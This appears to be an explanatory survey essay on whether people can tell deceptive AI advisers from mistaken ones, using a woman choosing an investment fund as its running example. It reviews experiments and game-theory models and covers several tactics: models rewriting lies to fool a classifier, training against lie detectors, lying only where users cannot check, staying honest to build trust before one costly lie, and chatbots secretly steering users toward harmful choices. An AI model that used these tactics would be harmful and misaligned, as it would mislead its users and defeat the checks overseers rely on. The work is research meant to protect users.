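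Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives a guilty agent the chance to deny it convincingly, and that players may accuse an agent only after making up their minds. Questions about facts may have failed because both agents knew the same facts of the case and players could not check the rest.

The agents' style was more revealing than their answers to these questions. Candussio and colleagues compared four simple features:

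| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The deceptive agent was three times as likely to turn a question back on the player, and it hedged almost twice as often. The difference in ellipses could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues then used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds them up, to guess which agent was deceptive. It was right in 75.6% of games. Question marks were the most useful feature. Length was the least useful, but choosing the agent that wrote fewer words was still right 60.8% of the time.

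This is the opposite of the result for human liars, where the differences were faint and people used them about as well as they could. In the game, players seem largely to have missed the differences even though they were visible on the screen.

However, the comparison with the classifier is somewhat unfair to the players. The classifier learned its weights from hundreds of games with the right answers supplied. Players had no such training, and nobody suggested counting question marks. They might have done much better after 50 games.

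Unlike the woman choosing a fund, they also knew that exactly one of the agents was deceptive, and they could compare it with an honest agent answering about the same events. When lies are rare, a detector that judges single statements can flag more truths than lies. If 5% of statements were lies, and the detector were right about 76% of truths and 76% of lies, only 14% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

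### Advisers that always lie and advisers that rarely do

A few players tried a question from a well-known riddle. Two guards stand before two doors, one leading to safety and the other to danger. One guard always tells the truth and the other always lies. A traveller who does not know which guard is which may ask one question. The solution is to ask either guard which door the other would call safe, and take the opposite door. The truthful guard accurately reports the liar's false answer, and the liar misreports the truthful guard's answer, so both name the dangerous door.

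An adviser that always lies can be as useful as an honest one, because its lies are completely predictable. If it always lies about which of two funds is cheaper, an investor who knows this can buy the one it calls more expensive. An adviser that lies at random half the time is useless to her but does no harm if she ignores it. One that lies 5% of the time is harder to deal with. Reversing its advice would make her wrong 95% of the time, so she does best to believe it every time, which means accepting every lie it tells.

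An adviser that rarely lies is hard to expose. Suppose a user tests a chatbot with 20 questions whose answers she already knows. A chatbot that always lies fails on the first question. One that lies at random 5% of the time has a 36% chance of answering all 20 truthfully. One that lies only when the user cannot know the answer will pass however many questions she asks.

The deceptive agent in RogueAI could choose when to lie, so the riddle's question should not have worked on it. Players asked a similar question in 6.7% of games and won 57.1% of those, almost exactly the average win rate.

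### Why a telltale style may not last

The deceptive agent's style may come largely from its instructions. In all three stories, Candussio and colleagues told it to divert the conversation if the player asked how it had committed the offence or where it had been at the time, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. They told the truthful agent to explain anything it left out, which would make its answers longer. A chatbot with different instructions, or one that had learned to deceive without instructions, might have a different style.

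The signs are also easy to remove. An operator could instruct a chatbot to stop asking questions and to write answers of a fixed length. Developers could also train a model against a classifier, rewarding the model whenever the classifier labels its deceptive answers honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), cited by Candussio and colleagues, found that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or can make it evade the detector. An adviser might drop its hedges in any case, because hesitant answers are less persuasive.

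*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models are good at this kind of disguise. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish true from false accounts of events, with 78% accuracy. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, then tried to reverse the classifier's label by rewriting accounts without changing their meaning. They had up to ten attempts at each account and saw the classifier's label after every attempt. The analysis covers 223 such efforts by people and 278 by the model.

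| Task | Success by people | Success by Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie sound true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth sound like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The model also needed fewer attempts to reach its most truthful-sounding version of a lie, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2 for people. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests that people deliberately added or removed signs of lying, while the model made much the same changes to every text, and those changes happened to make any text look more truthful. That would explain why the model did so badly at the reverse task.

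The results show only that the model could fool this classifier. Pfründer and colleagues did not ask human readers which versions they believed, and the accounts were personal stories, not advice. They also used only accounts that the classifier had originally judged correctly and with confidence. Still, Llama 3.3 fooled the classifier without special training, by rewriting the accounts and checking the classifier's verdict, and a developer who wanted to hide a deceptive style could do the same.

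A deceptive agent that changes its style still has something to hide. If it stops deflecting questions, it must either answer them falsely or leave something out. A false answer gives the user a claim she may be able to check. So rather than counting question marks, she is better off asking a question with a definite answer, such as what the fund charges each year, and noting whether the agent gives one.

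RogueAI also provides limited evidence about AI deception in general. The game used three invented crimes, one underlying model and one language, Italian. Its players were festival visitors with nothing at stake, and a suspect under interrogation behaves differently from an adviser nobody has accused.

### Bad advice from a compromised chatbot

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) studied people who had no reason to expect deception. They told 15 participants, none of them security professionals, that the study was a test of a new chatbot for setting up a work laptop. The five tasks were choosing a password, configuring a firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. For each participant's first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, Lit and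 colleagues secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four letters. The order of the tasks varied, so each task came with harmful advice for some participants.

Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They also report that participants used bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 tasks, which is fewer than the first two figures imply. By either count, people followed the bad advice about half the time or more. No participant reported suspecting that anyone had tampered with the chatbot.

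Participants noticed some of the bad advice. Five of the six who got bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, since the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked is obvious. But four of six trusted the chatbot's bad advice about antivirus software, which was to run several programs at once in case one caught what another had missed. That sounds sensible, but such programs interfere with each other. Some participants followed advice they doubted because they didn't know what else to do. Accurate directions to the right menu also made people trust the chatbot more, even when it told them to change the wrong setting there.

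Some participants who noticed bad advice explained it as a mistake. The chatbot advised one participant to disable the screen lock, and the participant assumed it was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. In the experiments on learning from an adviser's record, participants likewise could not tell whether an adviser had made an honest error or had been instructed to mislead.

The mistake was natural because the sound chatbot also made errors. It told some participants that they could wait up to 30 minutes before the screen locked, which nobody had trained it to say. A participant could therefore have received similar bad advice from either chatbot, and she could not have told from the wording whether it was bad by accident or by design.

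With 15 participants, the study cannot show how often such an attack would succeed. The task descriptions told people to act on the chatbot's advice, and they had no internet access to check it, so they probably complied more than they would have at home. But the attack was also cruder than a real one could be. Lit and colleagues rotated the bad advice through all five topics, while a real attacker could be honest about screen locks and save the bad advice for firewalls and antivirus software, which participants understood least.

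### When the difference matters

Sometimes the woman doesn't need to know whether bad advice was an error or a deception. If the chatbot misstates a fund's charge and she finds the correct figure in the prospectus, she can use that figure. If a chatbot is usually wrong, she should stop using it whatever the reason. The cause matters when she has found some bad advice and has to decide how much of the rest to believe.

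Honest errors tend to occur where questions are difficult. A deceptive adviser puts its false answers where checking is weakest and where they bring it the most. Suppose that the woman asks two chatbots the same 100 questions and that she can easily check 50 of them. Each chatbot gives 20 wrong answers:

| | Wrong answers among the 50 easy to check | Wrong answers among the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
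| **Mistaken chatbot** | 5 | 15 |
| **Deceptive chatbot** | 0 | 20 |

If she checks ten of the easy questions, she will find on average one error by the mistaken chatbot and none by the deceptive one. She will then prefer the deceptive chatbot, even though it is wrong more often on the questions she cannot check. Her checks mislead her about the deceptive chatbot's other answers, but they give her a useful if optimistic idea of the mistaken chatbot's, which she can correct by trusting it less on harder questions.

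She would do better to choose ten of the 100 questions at random and check the answers properly, even where this takes an afternoon or a call to the fund company. She would then expect to find two wrong answers from either chatbot, with only about a one-in-ten chance of finding none from the deceptive one. If she can't do that many difficult checks, she should check the answers that would harm her most if they were false. Nobody can check the answers to some questions in time, such as which fund will do better over the next 20 years.

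The cause also affects how she should talk to the chatbot. If it is mistaken, it may give better advice when she describes her savings and plans more fully, tells it which figures are out of date, or asks it to reconsider. A deceptive chatbot could use the same information to work out what she does not know and which arguments would persuade her. Asking it to explain its advice would help only if the explanation were honest. She might report an error to the company that runs the chatbot, but a deception may come from the company itself.

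A series of errors may show an investor whether her adviser is deceptive or mistaken, if she can discover enough of them. Suppose she finds eight errors in a chatbot's comparisons of funds, and all eight favour funds sold by its operator. If the errors were independent and equally likely to favour either side, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But errors with a common cause can also all favour the same side. A chatbot with old data might understate the charges of every fund that has recently raised them, and the operator's funds might be among these. She could check what the chatbot says about other companies' funds that have recently raised their charges. If it gets those right, old data is an unlikely explanation.

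## Whether the truth is easier to argue for

The woman choosing a fund may never find out whether her chatbot is deceptive. She would still be fairly safe if deceptive arguments were less convincing than honest ones, so that a chatbot pushing the more expensive fund usually failed to persuade her. People who propose having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge also hope that honest arguments are more convincing.

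The hope that the truth is easier to argue for comes in several versions. A modest version is that true answers win more often than false ones, averaged over many people and questions. A stronger version is that people who know something about a subject will see through false arguments about it. The strongest is that even people who know nothing about the subject can avoid being deceived, provided they can ask questions.

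### Why false claims might be harder to defend

True statements are consistent with one another because they describe the same world. If the woman asks an honest chatbot what a fund charges, how that compares with last year and what she would pay on 10,000 dollars, it can answer each question from the facts. A deceptive chatbot has to invent answers that agree with one another and with anything she already knows, and each further question is another chance to make a mistake. If this argument is right, the truth advantage should grow as the listener knows more and asks more questions.

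The truth may not always be easier to argue for. Inventing a consistent story is hard for a human liar, but a language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question in seconds and can draw on the whole conversation to do so. A deceptive adviser may not need to invent anything, since it can mislead by leaving facts out. The truth can also be less convincing than a lie, for instance when the better of two investment funds has the higher advertised fee.

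### A quiz with money on both sides

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people to test the modest version. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

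Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%.

Most of Claude's apparent 43-point truth advantage comes from what the quiz takers already knew. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so a persuader who said nothing would seem to have persuaded about 70% of people of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 points.

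It is more informative to compare people's accuracy with and without a persuader. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. So it did slightly more harm with false answers than good with true ones. Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%, a change of 7.8 points either way. (With only two possible answers, accuracy under truthful persuasion ought to equal the share of people who followed the persuader, but the figures Liu and colleagues report for these differ by six or seven points.)

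Claude argued for each side about equally often, so the quiz takers it advised were right about 69% of the time overall, a little less often than people who worked alone.

### Choosing between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people almost exactly the woman's problem. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. Whatever the index did, an investor's final value was proportional to:

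(x − order fee) × (1 − management fee)

Someone who invests 45 units per period does better with the first provider, because 43 × 0.91 is 39.1 while 39 × 0.97 is 37.8. Someone who invests 100 does better with the second, by 91.2 to 89.2. The better choice switches at about 67 units. One provider was therefore always better for a given investor, regardless of how the market moved or how she felt about risk.

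The adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Greubel and colleagues told it to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. When they asked it neutrally which provider was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. In the terms used earlier, the model had the ability to give good advice, and the instruction determined whether it had goodwill.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. That rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better one and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Investors therefore followed the chatbot more often when its advice was good (87%) than when it was bad (66%).

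Greubel and colleagues expected people to be warier of a chatbot with a stake in the outcome. They told another group of investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice, but not which choice would earn it. This disclosure made no detectable difference. Of these investors, 90.0% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 35.2% did so when it promoted the worse one. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since the margin of error when the chatbot promoted the worse provider was about eight points.

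Human advisers on commission were less effective than the chatbot. With ordinary participants as advisers, 80.1% of investors chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it, and 48.8% chose it when the adviser promoted the worse one. In a smaller test with people who said they worked as financial advisers, the figures were 82.2% and 38.4%. The professionals were almost as good as the chatbot at persuading people to choose the worse provider, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

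### How large the advantage is

In both experiments, false advice could lower accuracy more than true advice could raise it, because most people were right to begin with. To allow for this, the table divides the change in accuracy by the share of people whose minds the adviser could have changed. If 70 people in 100 would be right alone and only 55 are right after hearing a false argument, the argument has overturned 15 of 70 right answers, or about 21%. The table covers both experiments, including a follow-up by Liu and colleagues with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and partly different questions.

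| Adviser | Right without advice | Wrong answers corrected by true advice | Right answers overturned by false advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu) | 70.2% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu) | 75.3% | 34% | 23% |
| Paid humans (Liu) | 70.2% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini, neutral (Greubel) | 63.7% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the bank (Greubel) | 63.7% | 72% | 45% |
| Ordinary people on commission (Greubel) | 63.7% | 45% | 23% |
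| Professionals on commission (Greubel) | 63.7% | 51% | 40% |

These are approximate net changes, since nobody recorded what each person would have answered alone. Still, true advice does better in every row, so the modest version of the hope seems correct. But part of the gap may have nothing to do with the arguments. People who would have been wrong were perhaps less sure of their answers, and unsure people are easier to move in any direction.

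Even with an advantage of this size, finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose that an adviser is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and that someone agrees with it. At the rates Liu and colleagues found, the chance that this person is right is 88.6 / (88.6 + 45.7), or 66%. In the fund experiment it is only 57%.

In both experiments, people would have done better with the AI than alone only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. An honest adviser easily meets that standard, and so do many mistaken ones. A deceptive adviser can also meet it and still do harm, because it chooses which questions to lie about. An average over randomly chosen questions therefore overstates how well people are protected against it. It also doesn't need to convince most of its users, since a bank can profit from steering one customer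 in six into a more expensive fund.

One well-known result seems to contradict this. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline, which was sometimes wrong. Some also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. All participants could then revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones.

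Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change people's ratings. A person who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point if she believes an honest explanation, but down by 3 if she believes a deceptive one. The finding is worrying evidence of the damage false explanations can do, but it does not show that they are better arguments.

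### People who know something about the subject

The best evidence for the second version comes from Jones and colleagues. They found a truth advantage only among people who were already confident of their answers (84% against 57% in the first conversations of two experiments), and they found none when the AI gave a hint without arguing for it.

The fund experiment is less encouraging. Greubel and colleagues divided their investors by how much they had chosen to invest. Those who invested 67 units or more tended to know more about finance, and 87.7% of them chose the better provider without advice, compared with 28.1% of those who invested less. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider, these shares fell to 48.4% and 15.8%. The chatbot overturned about 45% of the good choices in both groups, so the investors who had seemed more knowledgeable were no better protected.

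The large investors may not have known as much as their score suggests. The second provider, with its low management fee, was better for them and worse for small investors, yet most people in both groups chose it when they had no advice. Many probably picked it because its percentage was lower. Someone who chose that way has no answer when a chatbot correctly points out that the other provider charges less per payment. To resist that argument, they would need to know why the second provider is still better for them.

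In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. People who did better on a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers were not detectably harder to deceive.

Knowledge did help as Liu and colleagues' quiz went on. Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders on the first question, but its influence fell by about a point with each question, while the humans' influence stayed the same. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

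In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an AI that was always wrong lost no influence unless participants learned the right answers. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues' participants started out wrong on two of the first four questions, whereas Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could answer 70% correctly on their own and so had more chances to catch a lie. Claude also repeated turns of phrase more than human persuaders did, which may have become tiresome, but that would not explain why its true arguments stayed persuasive.

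The decline was also slow. If it was steady, people followed Claude towards wrong answers about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth. The 39% is still well above the 30% who would have been wrong without a persuader, even though Claude had by then argued for wrong answers about half the time.

### People who can ask questions

Most of these advisers could answer questions, but few people asked many. In the fund experiment, investors could send the chatbot up to ten messages but most often sent one. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had just over two exchanges with Claude per question.

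An investor might only have needed to ask how much of each payment would be left after fees with each provider. She knew all the fees, so she could have checked the two figures on a calculator. The chatbot would have had to answer correctly, give a wrong figure she could catch, or avoid the question. But she would have needed to know to ask this question, and most people who know that can do the sum themselves.

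Longer conversations do not seem to help much by themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss invented dilemmas with an AI. Some were about purchases and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as making an unnecessarily large purchase or blaming oneself. One version of the AI tried to serve the user. Another secretly aimed to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

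| Changed to a harmful option | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's summary gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral AI, but the difference from the other two is large either way. The list of tactics added almost nothing to these rates, so an operator who wanted to mislead customers would not need expertise in psychology.

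About 87% of people who discussed purchases with the misleading AI that had a hidden aim but no tactics called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral AI. Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether participants suspected an ulterior motive, but 13% mentioned signs of one unprompted. This rose to 29% when the AI also used the tactics, so the tactics may have made it easier to catch without making it more effective.

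This is an imperfect test of whether the truth is easier to argue for. The neutral AI was not trying to persuade anyone, three of the four options were harmful, and nobody could lose real money. But the harmful options still won, even though these were open conversations in which people could have asked why the AI favoured an option.

In Jones and colleagues' comparison of hints with conversations, the AI persuaded more people of false answers when it could argue for them. The woman may learn more by asking her chatbot questions, but she also gives it more chances to persuade her.

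### What makes the arguments persuasive

Researchers have proposed several reasons why AI advisers persuade people so well. Any that apply equally to lies would give the truth no advantage.

One proposed explanation for Claude's greater persuasiveness is that it expresses more conviction. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its greater success. However, DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models used fewer of these words than their human opponents and were still more persuasive.

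Hackenburg and colleagues offer better evidence that the amount of information affects persuasion. They had AI models and human persuaders try to change people's views on British policy questions. The AI moved people by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, moved them by about 8 points after days of notice and paid research. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

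Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) likewise reports no evidence that making more false claims was linked to greater persuasiveness, after accounting for the total number of claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

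If people are persuaded by how much an adviser says, a deceptive adviser may have an advantage, because it can keep inventing claims in favour of the more expensive fund after an honest one would have run out of facts. But volume cannot be the whole explanation. The chatbot in the fund experiment usually had only one message to answer, and the length of its replies did not account for its lead over human advisers.

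A third proposal is that people accept an explanation because it sounds complete. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a false verdict from the AI without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points. People believed false headlines less when the explanation, even if true, would not have implied the verdict. Danry and colleagues did not detect such a difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

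The only mechanism that gives honest advisers some help is that a false conclusion can't follow logically from true premises. A deceptive adviser must either reason badly, which people sometimes notice, or start from a false premise, which they usually can't check. Current models reason well enough that most deceptive ones will presumably start from false premises. The woman should therefore spend less time checking the chatbot's logic and more time checking its figures.

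### Newer models

None of the experiments with right and wrong answers used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. GPT-3 is very old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 date from 2024, and GPT-5 mini is more recent but small. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they measured opinions about policy, which can't be scored as right or wrong, so their results cannot show whether the truth advantage has grown or shrunk.

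The comparisons with human persuaders suggest that the truth's advantage will shrink as persuaders become more skilled. Claude beat the paid humans by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. GPT-5 mini, presented as the bank's chatbot, beat ordinary people on commission by 9.9 and 13.6 points respectively. Greater skill helped false arguments more, partly because true ones already succeeded almost nine times in ten and had little room to improve.

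More capable models might also refuse to argue for answers they can identify as wrong, which would make their skill matter less. But safeguards did not stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek v3 from misleading quiz takers, and GPT-5 mini promoted the worse fund when told to.

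## Advisers that build a reputation before misleading

The advisers in most of these experiments argued for whichever answer the experimenter assigned them. An adviser with its own interests can choose when to mislead, and it may gain most by being honest for a long time first. Economists have studied such advisers since the 1980s, mostly with mathematical models in which each side pursues its own interests and expects the other to do the same.

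### What costless messages can convey

In the simplest case, an adviser gives one piece of advice, and the listener knows how its interests differ from hers. The adviser faces no penalty for what it says, and she can't check whether it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. The further its interests are from the listener's, the less she can learn.

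Suppose the woman choosing a fund has 10,000 dollars and asks her chatbot how much of it to invest. As far as she knows, the best amount for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000 dollars. The chatbot knows that amount, but it earns a commission and would like her to invest 1,000 dollars more. If she took its figures literally, it would add 1,000 dollars to them. Once she learned to subtract 1,000, it would add 2,000, and eventually its figures would mean nothing.

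A vaguer message can still inform her. Suppose "a little" means between 0 and 3,000 dollars, "a lot" means between 3,000 and 10,000, and she invests the midpoint of the range the chatbot names, either 1,500 or 6,500. If the best amount is 2,000, the chatbot's target is 3,000. Since 1,500 is closer to that target than 6,500, it truthfully says "a little". The table shows the most she could learn from chatbots with different interests.

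| Extra amount the chatbot wants her to invest | Most messages she can tell apart | Her average distance from the best amount |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 | $660 |
| $500 | 3 | $1,030 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $1,450 |
| $2,500 or more | 1 | $2,500 |

In the last row every message means the same thing, so she might as well invest 5,000 dollars without asking. This can also happen with a less biased chatbot, because if she ignores everything it says, it has no reason to say anything informative. Crawford and Sobel's proof that advice takes this form contained some errors, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.

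### A friend or an enemy

In practice the woman does not know whether, or how far, the chatbot's interests differ from hers. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener in this position. Her adviser is either a friend, who wants what she wants and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who gains when she decides badly. She asks a series of questions, some more important than others, and learns after each one whether the advice was true.

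Suppose a user asks a chatbot about ten small purchases and then about her savings. A deceptive chatbot would gain $5 by lying about a purchase and $300 by lying about the savings. If it lies about the first purchase, she finds out and ignores it from then on, so it gains $5 but loses the chance to gain $300. It does better to answer the first ten questions truthfully and lie on the eleventh. That lie exposes it, so it can mislead her only once. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this as the typical pattern in models of this kind, in which an adviser builds trust, exploits it and thereby destroys it.

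The woman may anticipate this. If she knew that every enemy would wait until the question about her savings to lie, she would trust the early answers completely and be wary of the answer to that question. An enemy would then gain less by waiting and be more tempted to lie early, because she would be sure to believe an early lie. When both sides reason this way, some enemies lie early and expose themselves, so a good record is at least weak evidence that an adviser is a friend.

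An enemy adviser gives good advice while it waits for a chance to mislead. Sobel argues that the value of a reputation explains why people can work together for years without a binding contract. Someone who asks an enemy many small questions and never an important one may benefit quite a lot from its advice.

### What ten right answers prove

How much a good record should reassure her depends on how she thinks an enemy would behave. Suppose that a friend is always right, that an enemy lies with probability q on each question, and that she starts with a probability p that her adviser is a friend. After n right answers, Bayes' rule gives:

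probability of a friend = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

If she starts at even odds that her adviser is a friend, and an enemy lies one time in five, the chance that an enemy would give ten right answers in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After ten right answers, the probability that her adviser is a friend rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107), or about 90%. But if every enemy waits until the eleventh question to lie, friends and enemies are equally certain to give ten right answers, so the probability stays at 50%.

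| Right answers so far | Enemy lies one time in five | Enemy waits for the eleventh question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |

She sees the same answers in both columns. If she wrongly assumes that enemies lie at a steady rate, she will be 90% sure that her adviser is not an enemy just before a question on which it has a 50% chance of misleading her.

A more cautious woman might allow for both kinds of enemy, giving a friend a 50% chance and each kind of enemy 25%. Ten right answers raise the probability of a friend to 64%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk then comes from enemies that are waiting for the important question. More right answers before that question can't raise the probability of a friend above 67%, because a good record only rules out the enemies that lie early.

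Real advisers also make honest mistakes, so a deceptive one can pass off a lie as a mistake. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to financial gurus and company insiders whose information is imperfect. They found that an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. If a friend is wrong one time in ten and an enemy three times in ten, one wrong answer lowers the probability that an adviser is a friend from 50% to 25%. Five right answers then raise it to 54%, so an enemy can regain trust and lie again.

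### Testing the tactic on people

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had students in Paris play a version of Sobel's game over 20 rounds. In each round a sender knew whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver estimated the number and then learned the truth. In the standard version, a fifth of the senders were computers that never lied. The rest were students who earned more the further the receiver's estimate was from the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

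About 28% of the student senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, twice the share that standard theory predicts. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. At these rates, 22 receivers in every 100 would face a student using this tactic and 20 would face a computer, so receivers should have been wary of a perfect record over four rounds.

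Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% trusted the sender more with every round, including the fifth, and only 24% became more cautious when the stakes rose. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain most of their results by assuming that three-quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes an enemy is equally likely to lie in any round, the mistake that made the woman 90% sure of her adviser.

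People can learn to avoid this mistake. In some sessions, Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers what the senders were trying to do. Senders who used the tactic still did better than others in the first two games, but not reliably from the third game onwards. The woman choosing a fund may invest her savings only once, so she will not get to practise. The experiment also made the tactic somewhat easier to anticipate than it would be in real life, because receivers knew that student senders had to lie in about half of the 20 rounds.

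### Advisers that nobody is following

An enemy in Sobel's model is honest first and lies later, but when advisers compete for attention, an adviser can benefit from lying first and being honest later. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) studied two advisers with one client. In each round, the client chose an adviser to bet on black or white for her. Both advisers saw the same evidence about which colour would win, and each announced how likely black was to win. The client heard both announcements, saw the result and chose again.

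Kurvers and colleagues assumed that clients reward advisers who are confidently right and penalise those who are confidently wrong. If both advisers say the same thing, neither gains on the other, so an ignored adviser who honestly agrees with the favourite will stay ignored. Suppose the favourite has 80% of the client's confidence and says black has a five in nine chance of winning, while the ignored adviser says white is certain to win. If white wins, the ignored adviser's share rises from 20% to 56% and the client switches to it. If black wins, the ignored adviser loses only the little influence it had. A strategic adviser should therefore stay close to the truth while the client favours it and contradict its rival while the client favours the rival.

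Seven studies tested this with 802 people, who chose between two programmed advisers over 20 rounds. One adviser always reported the evidence honestly. The other, strategic adviser was also honest when chosen, but when ignored it contradicted weak evidence. People increasingly chose the strategic adviser in six of the studies, and the seventh showed a similar trend that could have been due to chance. Groups of five who voted on an adviser and pairs who could discuss the choice also favoured the strategic one.

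People were usually most likely to switch when they had just lost a bet that the other adviser had spoken against. When the evidence is weak, people can learn very little from a loss about who gave better advice, even though switching after one seems sensible. If a rival chatbot correctly predicts that the woman's fund will fall, she should give it little credit, because one correct prediction about something so uncertain could easily be luck.

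Clients in these studies lost nothing by switching, because the strategic adviser became honest as soon as they chose it. Kurvers and colleagues did not test an adviser that won clients in this way and then exploited them. They also point out that human advisers in earlier experiments lied less than would have been optimal in theory. Advisers who were ignored tended to exaggerate their confidence in what the evidence suggested instead of contradicting it.

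### The Confidence Game

Sobel's listener is uncertain only about her adviser's motives. Someone using an AI system usually doesn't know how capable it is either, and she may never find out whether advice she rejected was good. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models both of these limits on what the user knows. In its example, a software engineer can write each new piece of a program herself or pay an AI agent to write it.

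A finished piece is worth 1.00 to her. Writing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.50, while the agent charges 0.10 and may fail. She should therefore delegate only if the agent is more than 60% likely to succeed. Each of the two rounds goes as follows, with the numbers from Arghal and colleagues' main experiment.

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%.
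2. The agent reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, and a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.
3. The engineer either delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.
5. She revises her beliefs about whether the agent is honest and whether it is able.

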